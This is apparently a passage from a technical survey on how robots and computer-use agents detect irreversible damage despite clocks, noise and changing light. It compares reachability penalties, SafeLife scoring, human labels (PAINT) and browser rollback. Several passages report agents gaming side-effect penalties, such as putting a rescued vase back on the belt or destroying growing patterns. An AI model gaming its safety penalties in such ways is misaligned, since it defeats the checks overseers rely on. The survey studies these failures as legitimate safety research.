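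A moving camera links almost everything in view to the robot's actions. When the robot rolls forward, the wallpaper, the vase and the television all shift in the image, and the movement can be detected from any of them. Uncontrolled camera movement is also hard to filter out. Across three simulated tasks, the model of Wang and colleagues scored an average of 801 without distractions, 598 with a video in the background, and 254 when the camera also drifted at random. Dreamer, an ordinary world model, scored 849, 228 and 99 in the same conditions, so the separation helped considerably but was far from complete.

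The robot can also block its own view. *CF-JEPA* (2026), which uses only the controllable part of its encoding to choose actions, reports that the split works well for background pixels and noise but can't capture things that interfere directly with the task, such as an object blocking the view. If the arm is in front of the vase, no encoder given only the current frame can determine whether the vase is intact.

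### Separating without discarding

An encoder can separate the controllable part of a scene from the rest and still keep both. *Iso-Dream* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) presents a world model with three branches. One predicts the changes that depend on the agent's actions, with help from a one-step inverse model. Another predicts the changes that happen regardless of those actions, and the third stores the fixed background.

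The uncontrolled branch had different uses in different tasks. In control tasks with a video playing in the background, it was trained to capture the video and then ignored when choosing actions. In a driving simulator, it predicted where other vehicles were going, and the policy used those predictions. The car did better with the predictions than with only the branch's current state, and it did worse without the inverse model. An encoder that kept only the controllable part would have discarded information about things the agent doesn't control, which was useful here.

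In the driving task, it is also hard to separate what the car controls from what it doesn't. The camera sat on the car's roof, so the car's movement could change every pixel. Pan and colleagues therefore treated the other vehicles as partly controllable and let both branches contribute to the same areas of the image.

Another experiment used recordings of real robots with bouncing balls added. The balls moved predictably and independently of the robot, so they resembled a clock more than static does. The model predicted later frames more accurately than the competing methods, and its masks roughly separated the robot from the balls. These results don't show how much information about the balls remained in the controllable branch, and a precedence classifier would exploit that information.

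Pan and colleagues first tried to use one architecture for every environment, but found that choosing the right structure required prior knowledge of each one. Someone had to know beforehand that background videos don't matter and other cars do. For a household robot, someone would have to make the same decision about everything in view.

*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) divides the encoding into four groups, by whether the agent can control the information and whether it helps predict the reward. The paper reports that the groups relevant to reward are separate from changes such as a new background. For a tidying robot, a broken vase should end up in the group that is controllable but irrelevant to reward. A reversibility estimator could use both controllable groups and leave out the other two. However, the vase is a harder test than a new background, because the reward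 doesn't help the model represent it.

### Relying on a second check

One defence of these encoders is that they don't have to keep all the information in an image. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their encoder may discard information that later tasks need, but they consider this desirable. A designer could accept the loss and add a second check for whatever the encoder drops.

Adding separate inputs works well for hazards that somebody can list in advance. The robot can read its battery level from a gauge and the collection time from a calendar, and use dedicated detectors for traffic lights and people. For tasks that end as soon as the agent earns its reward, Lamb and colleagues suggest also training the encoder to predict the reward. That would restore the colour of the red block to the representation, but not a vase that doesn't affect the reward.

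Unexpected damage is harder to detect. A second estimator could check the whole image, but with a clock in view it may flag every step as irreversible. The robot then can't move if an alarm from either check stops it. If stopping requires both alarms, the second check doesn't help, because damage that the encoder has dropped never triggers the first.

Suppose instead that the second check ignores clocks and that each check misses 20% of all damage. If their misses are independent, only 4% gets past both. But if both learned from recordings in which no vase ever broke, they may miss the same cases, and up to 20% gets past. Justifying the defence therefore requires showing how much the second check catches of the damage that the first one misses, not just that its overall miss rate is low.

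## Keeping the full observation and changing the comparison

An encoder that discards the clock may also discard the vase. Another approach is to keep the whole observation and compare it with something that includes the same clock. A robot could compare the room with how it would look by now if the robot had done nothing, or with how much the room usually changes while the robot stands still. It could also ask a person. An agent that works on a computer could also check the machine's records of its own state.

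### The room as it would have been

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues worked out the first comparison in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). They wanted to penalise side effects, meaning disruptions that an agent's task doesn't require. Their penalty compares the actual state s with a baseline state s′. It uses the reachability of a state y from a state x,

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ^N],

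where N is the number of steps that policy π needs to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. When γ is 1, R is simply the best chance of ever getting there. The relative reachability penalty is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

This is the average loss of reachability over all |S| states y. With an inaction baseline, s′ is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing.

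A clock shows the same time in s and s′, so past clock readings are unreachable from both and add nothing to the penalty. We can test this in the three-cell corridor with the vase in R, where the robot is allowed to stand still. Adding a clock that counts from 0 to 101, when the episode ends, gives 510 combinations of room state and clock reading. The robot starts in M with the vase intact, and γ is 1.

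If the robot moves left, it loses access to only four of those combinations, such as being in M at this moment. If it moves right and breaks the vase, it loses 201, nearly all of which combine a later moment with an intact vase. The penalties are 0.008 for moving left and 0.394 for moving right. Without the clock they would be 0 and 0.4, so the clock makes almost no difference.

The choice of baseline isn't enough by itself. A simpler penalty, 1 − R(s; s′), depends only on whether the agent can get to the baseline state. By the time the robot has walked back to M, the clock has moved on, so both moves receive the maximum penalty of 1. (Krakovna and colleagues reject this measure for a different reason, which is that it penalises one broken vase as much as a hundred.)

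Random changes are harder to cancel. The actual room and the idle room are two separate runs, and passing clouds may leave one brighter than the other. The formula counts losses of reachability but not gains, so these differences don't average out. If the two reachabilities are independent and normally distributed with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.1, the average contribution is about 0.056 instead of zero. A simulator can avoid this by using the same random numbers in both runs, so the clouds match exactly. Otherwise the program has to average the reachabilities over many runs before subtracting them, and the noise then cancels only in expectation.

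Krakovna and colleagues also showed the effect of the wrong baseline in a grid world where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. When the penalty compared reachability with the starting state, the agent took the dish off, because the person eating the sushi would be an irreversible change. With the inaction baseline, it left the dish alone. A robot with the starting-state baseline might similarly lower its penalty by stopping the living-room clock.

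The inaction baseline can also lead an agent to undo what it was rewarded for doing. In another grid world, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. With a discounted penalty, the agent saved the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

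A stepwise baseline removes this incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. To catch damage that appears later, it has to simulate both outcomes further ahead. The penalty also depends on what doing nothing leads to. In a car on a winding road, letting go of the wheel causes a crash, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

All of this requires a model of the world. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model to predict the results of inaction, and they say the exact measure isn't tractable beyond grid worlds. Their program estimated R from experience. It began by treating every state as unreachable from every other, and corrected this as the agent found paths between them. If camera frames never repeated, the agent would hardly ever find a path back, and the estimate of R would again make recoverable states look irreversible.

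*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) uses a related penalty that doesn't need the reachability of every state. It preserves the agent's ability to earn a single auxiliary reward that is unrelated to the task. A clock can't affect this penalty unless the auxiliary reward depends on it, but for the same reason, breaking a vase may not affect the penalty either.

### Scoring damage in a world that changes by itself

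The experiments in that paper used SafeLife, a set of test worlds that Wainwright and Eckersley introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). SafeLife extends Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent walks around the grid and adds or removes living cells. Green patterns are fragile and stay broken once disturbed, while yellow patterns grow at random from cells called spawners and soon grow back if the agent disturbs them. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) notes that an agent in these worlds has to learn which changes are its own.

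Wainwright and Eckersley score side effects by comparing two runs, one with the agent and one without. Because the spawners are random, a single final state from each run would be of little use. The program lets both runs continue for 1,000 steps after the episode ends and records how often each type of cell occupied each square. It then computes the earth-mover distance between the two sets of frequencies, which is the least effort needed to turn one into the other. Moving a cell by d squares adds tanh(d/5) to the distance, and a missing or extra cell adds 1.

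A clock would cancel out here too, because both runs cover the same period. In a world without randomness, the distance between two idle runs is exactly zero. With spawners, it is still about 10% of the average number of random cells. This distance shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so reducing it to 1% would take 100,000 steps.

The same averaging would work on a noisy television. The 20 × 20 screen of static contributes 66.7 to the squared distance between two single frames, but only 0.067 to that between two averages of 1,000 frames. However, the score doesn't estimate reversibility. Moving an object five squares scores 0.76, most of the score for destroying it, even if the agent could easily push it back.

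Wainwright and Eckersley use this score only for testing. For training, they tried a much cruder penalty for every cell that differs from its starting state. The table gives the results for removing unwanted patterns in levels with spawners. All values except length are fractions of the maximum.

| Penalty per changed cell | Task performance | Episode length | Damage to green patterns | Disturbance of yellow patterns |
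|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The 0.09 in the first row is about what two idle runs would produce, so the agent without a penalty left the yellow patterns mostly alone. With a penalty of 0.5, the agent did only slightly less damage to the green patterns and spent most of the episode destroying yellow ones, because each new yellow cell counted against it. With a penalty of 1.5, it did almost nothing.

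In levels where the agent only had to find the exit, a penalty of 0.1 cut its success rate from 64% to 6.7%, while damage to green patterns stayed about the same (0.62 without the penalty and 0.65 with it).

This is the clearest experimental evidence of what an agent does when its safety penalty covers changes it didn't cause. The penalty counted changed cells instead of estimating reversibility, but a return test that compares the room with its first frame would create the same incentive. For example, a robot could close the curtains to keep changing daylight from altering the image.

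### Subtracting the usual change

A robot without a simulator can still estimate how much the room changes by itself. Rahaman and colleagues did something like this in their tomato-watering test, where h rose steadily as the plants dried. They kept a running average m of the rise in h,

m ← 0.95m + 0.05η,

and used −(η − m) as the agent's reward.

The same subtraction would remove a steady clock. If the clock adds c to every step and m starts at zero, the average includes half of c after 14 steps and 95% of it after 59. From then on, rolling across the carpet scores close to zero again, and a breaking vase still produces a spike.

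But many clocks don't move steadily. If each step lasts a second and a digital display changes once a minute, the display adds nothing for 59 steps and 60c on the next. By then the average has decayed to about 0.15c, and even if it includes the new jump, it rises only to 3.1c, so about 95% of the jump remains.

This could make a harmless clock harmful. In the simplified network for the vase world, one clock pixel that brightens at every step adds only 0.008 to each score, compared with 0.3 for a broken vase. If the same pixel changes only once every 60 steps, each change adds about 0.44, so the display triggers any alarm that a broken vase would. Comparing with an idle copy of the room would remove the jump, because both displays would change at the same moment, but it would need the simulator again.

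A running average also weakens the signal from real damage if the damage is steady. If a leaking pipe raises h by the same amount at every step, its signal halves within 14 steps, as the clock's does. The method suits only scores that add up, like h, and not precedence probabilities, which a clock can push to 1 at every step.

### Setting the tolerance from idle frames

For a return test, the robot could stand still for a while, record the distances between its camera frames, and set the tolerance just above the largest. No change that occurred during this period would then cause a false alarm.

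In the earlier greyscale example, a brightening of 0.1 adds 70.6 to the squared distance. If the light varied by that much while the robot stood still, the tolerance would have to be about 71. A white 5 × 5 vase that vanishes from a black background changes the squared distance by only 25, so the room would pass the return test with the vase gone. At full contrast, a vase would need to cover at least 72 pixels for the test to detect its disappearance. If it differed from its background by 0.3, it would need to cover 789 pixels, a square about 28 pixels wide.

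The test is most likely to detect the missing vase when the light has changed too, even though steady light should be the easier case. If the room brightens by 0.1 and the white vase vanishes, the distance is about 90.6, which is over the tolerance. If the light stays steady, the distance is only 25.

The tolerance also depends on the length of the idle period. With clouds that change the brightness by 0.01 per step, the average distance between idle frames reaches 25 after about 35 steps. A tolerance meant for chores longer than that would be too loose to detect the vase. A designer could use a separate tolerance for each time gap, so that quick chores get a stricter test, but five idle minutes in the morning wouldn't show how much the frames vary in the evening.

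A separate tolerance for each pixel would help with the television. Pixels on the screen would get a loose tolerance and those around the vase a tight one, so static wouldn't affect the test and it could still detect a missing vase, unless the vase stood in front of the screen. This doesn't help with daylight, because daylight changes every pixel and every tolerance would have to be loose.

### Labels from people

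People know that a clock doesn't matter, so a robot could learn from their judgements instead of from frame distances or time order. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method based on this idea, called PAINT. A person labels some of the states the agent has visited as reversible or irreversible, and a classifier learns to predict these labels. The agent learns to avoid states that the classifier predicts are irreversible. If it enters one anyway, it asks a person to reset the world.

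Judging every state individually would take far too long, but a person can label a whole trajectory by finding its first irreversible state. By definition, if the agent can get back from a state, it could also have got back from every earlier state on the same path, so every state after the first irreversible one is irreversible too. In a trajectory of 500 states, the person can label all of them with about nine answers by judging the middle state, then the middle of whichever half contains the first irreversible state, and so on.

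Xie and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks.

| Task | Irreversible event | Labels used | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Falling into a trench | 3,260 | One every 500 steps, on a fixed schedule |
| Moving a mug on a table | Dropping the mug out of reach | 1,021 | 80 |
| Inserting a peg | Dropping the peg off the table | 2,083 | 124 |
| Running at a set speed | Flipping onto its back | 8,748 | About 750 |

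In the maze, the 3,260 labels covered 200,000 states, or about 61 states per label. On the mug and peg tasks, the agent needed a reset about once every 25,000 steps. It needed resets far more often with the method of Eysenbach and colleagues and with Reversibility-Aware Exploration, to which the researchers had added a rule for requesting resets. A variant for the maze requested labels only when the classifier was uncertain and reached similar success rates with fewer than 100 labels.

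The inputs in these tests were short lists of numbers, such as the positions of the gripper and the mug, so the results don't show how PAINT would handle a camera image with a clock in it. The clock wouldn't affect the labels, but it might still affect the classifier's predictions. Every labelled trajectory starts out reversible, and any irreversible states come later. If the clock restarts with each trajectory and the split is equally likely to fall anywhere, the time alone predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. The vase predicts the label perfectly, so training should favour it over the clock, but the classifier may rely on the clock where the vase is small or hidden.

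This is still much better than precedence estimators, for which the clock is a perfect predictor. A designer could improve it further by collecting many long trajectories in which nothing breaks, so the classifier learns that late states can be reversible.

PAINT produced some false alarms even without a clock. In the maze, the classifier marked the route to the goal as reversible and almost everything else as irreversible, including places the agent could easily have left. Xie and colleagues regard this as useful because it kept the agent from exploring irrelevant areas. It would be less useful in a household robot that later had to work in the areas it had avoided.

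Splitting at the first irreversible state also gives every state after the first broken vase the same label, so the robot learns nothing about the other ninety-nine vases. A person could avoid this by starting a new trajectory that treats the broken vase as part of its initial state, but this would require more labels.

Repeated halving is also sensitive to mistakes, since one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half. If each of nine answers has a 20% chance of being wrong, all nine are right only 13% of the time. Xie and colleagues tested noise at this level in parts of the maze. To counter it, they asked about several neighbouring states and took the majority answer. With ten neighbours per question, the agent succeeded 60% of the time when the errors made trenches look reversible, and 80% when they made the edges of trenches look irreversible.

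### Checking what the computer recorded

Agents that operate websites and desktop programs face the same question as the robot when they try to undo a mistake, and their screens often contain clocks, advertisements and notifications. They also have the opposite problem, because two identical screens can hide an important difference, such as a changed configuration file (Bang, Park and colleagues, *Lost in Recovery*, 2026).

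They therefore judge a recovery by whether the original task can still be completed. They stop a successful run of the task partway through, lead the agent into an error and let it try to get back. Then they replay the remaining actions of the original run. The recovery counts as a success if the task still succeeds and the recovered screen matches the original one. To rule out bad luck, they use only runs that succeed on every repeat.

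Replay can ignore a clock without a special rule for clocks, because the time affects the outcome only if the task depends on it. The formal version of the screen match, however, requires the two observations to be equal, so a clock in the taskbar would prevent a match. When Bang and colleagues check that they have recreated a state before a test, they use a language model to judge whether the screens match.

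They also compared their test with three alternatives on agreement with human judgement. The full test won 82% of comparisons against replay alone, 63% against the screen match alone, and 54% against a judge based on GPT-5.4. The screen match evidently contributed more than the replay, which makes sense because replay detects only changes that affect the remaining actions. If the agent deleted a photograph while editing a spreadsheet, replay would miss the deletion because the spreadsheet task would still succeed.

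*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent that explores several courses of action and often has to return to an earlier page. To return, it repeats the earlier steps in a separate browser tab, comparing the page with a stored snapshot before each step. If anything doesn't match, it abandons the attempt and leaves the main tab unchanged. A false alarm therefore removes one option but does no damage.

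The agent can skip some of these steps by going straight to a page's address if the page looks the same after a refresh. This refresh check is a small version of the idle-frame test. A page that displays the current time could fail it, and the agent would then have to go through all the steps.

Dihan and colleagues also use a signal that doesn't depend on appearance. After each action, the program inspects the requests the browser sent. A GET request normally only fetches data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something on the server. If the program finds any of these four, it treats the action as destructive and stops trying to return to any earlier page. A flickering advertisement can't cause a false alarm just by changing its picture. But the rule detects changes to stored data, which aren't quite the same as irreversible changes. Putting a book in a shopping basket,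 for example, typically sends a POST request, and the user can take the book out again.

Other systems avoid the comparison by restoring a saved state. In *WebRollback* (2025), a language model decides after each action whether to continue or go back, another module picks the earlier state, and the program resets the browser to it. *Planarian* (2026) saves the entire sandbox, the closed-off environment in which an agent works, and can start new copies from any saved point. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) lists several related systems. CRAB bases how much it saves on the effects visible to the operating system, DeltaBox restores files and running processes, and AgentRewind saves both the agent's context and its environment.

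Saved states can be used to restore a computer, but comparing them isn't automatically a good way to judge whether an action has been undone. Computers keep logs and timestamps, so comparing every stored byte before and after an undone action would almost always reveal a difference. Somebody would have to choose which files count, just as somebody has to choose whether the wall clock counts. Restoring a snapshot avoids this choice because it restores the logs too. However, it can't recall an email that has already left the sandbox, and a robot has no snapshot from which to restore a living room.

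### What each remedy needs and what it misses

| Remedy | What it needs | False alarms that remain | Damage it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability with an inaction baseline | A model of the world, and reachability between states | Random changes that differ between the two runs | Harm that would have happened anyway |
| Running average of the rise in h | A few dozen steps of recent experience | Displays that change rarely | Slow, steady damage |
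| Tolerance from idle frames | Frames recorded while the robot stands still | Changes larger than any in the idle period | Anything that alters the image less than the light does |
| Labels from people (PAINT) | Hundreds to thousands of answers, and somebody to reset the world | Places the labels don't cover, and possibly late clock readings | Further damage after the first irreversible step |
| Replaying later actions | A repeatable task with a known outcome | Clocks on screen, if the screens must match exactly | Changes that the remaining actions don't depend on |
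| Inspecting browser requests | Access to the browser's traffic | Stored changes that are easy to undo | Changes that a site makes in response to a GET request |
| Restoring a snapshot | Control of the whole sandbox | None, since it compares nothing | Effects outside the sandbox |
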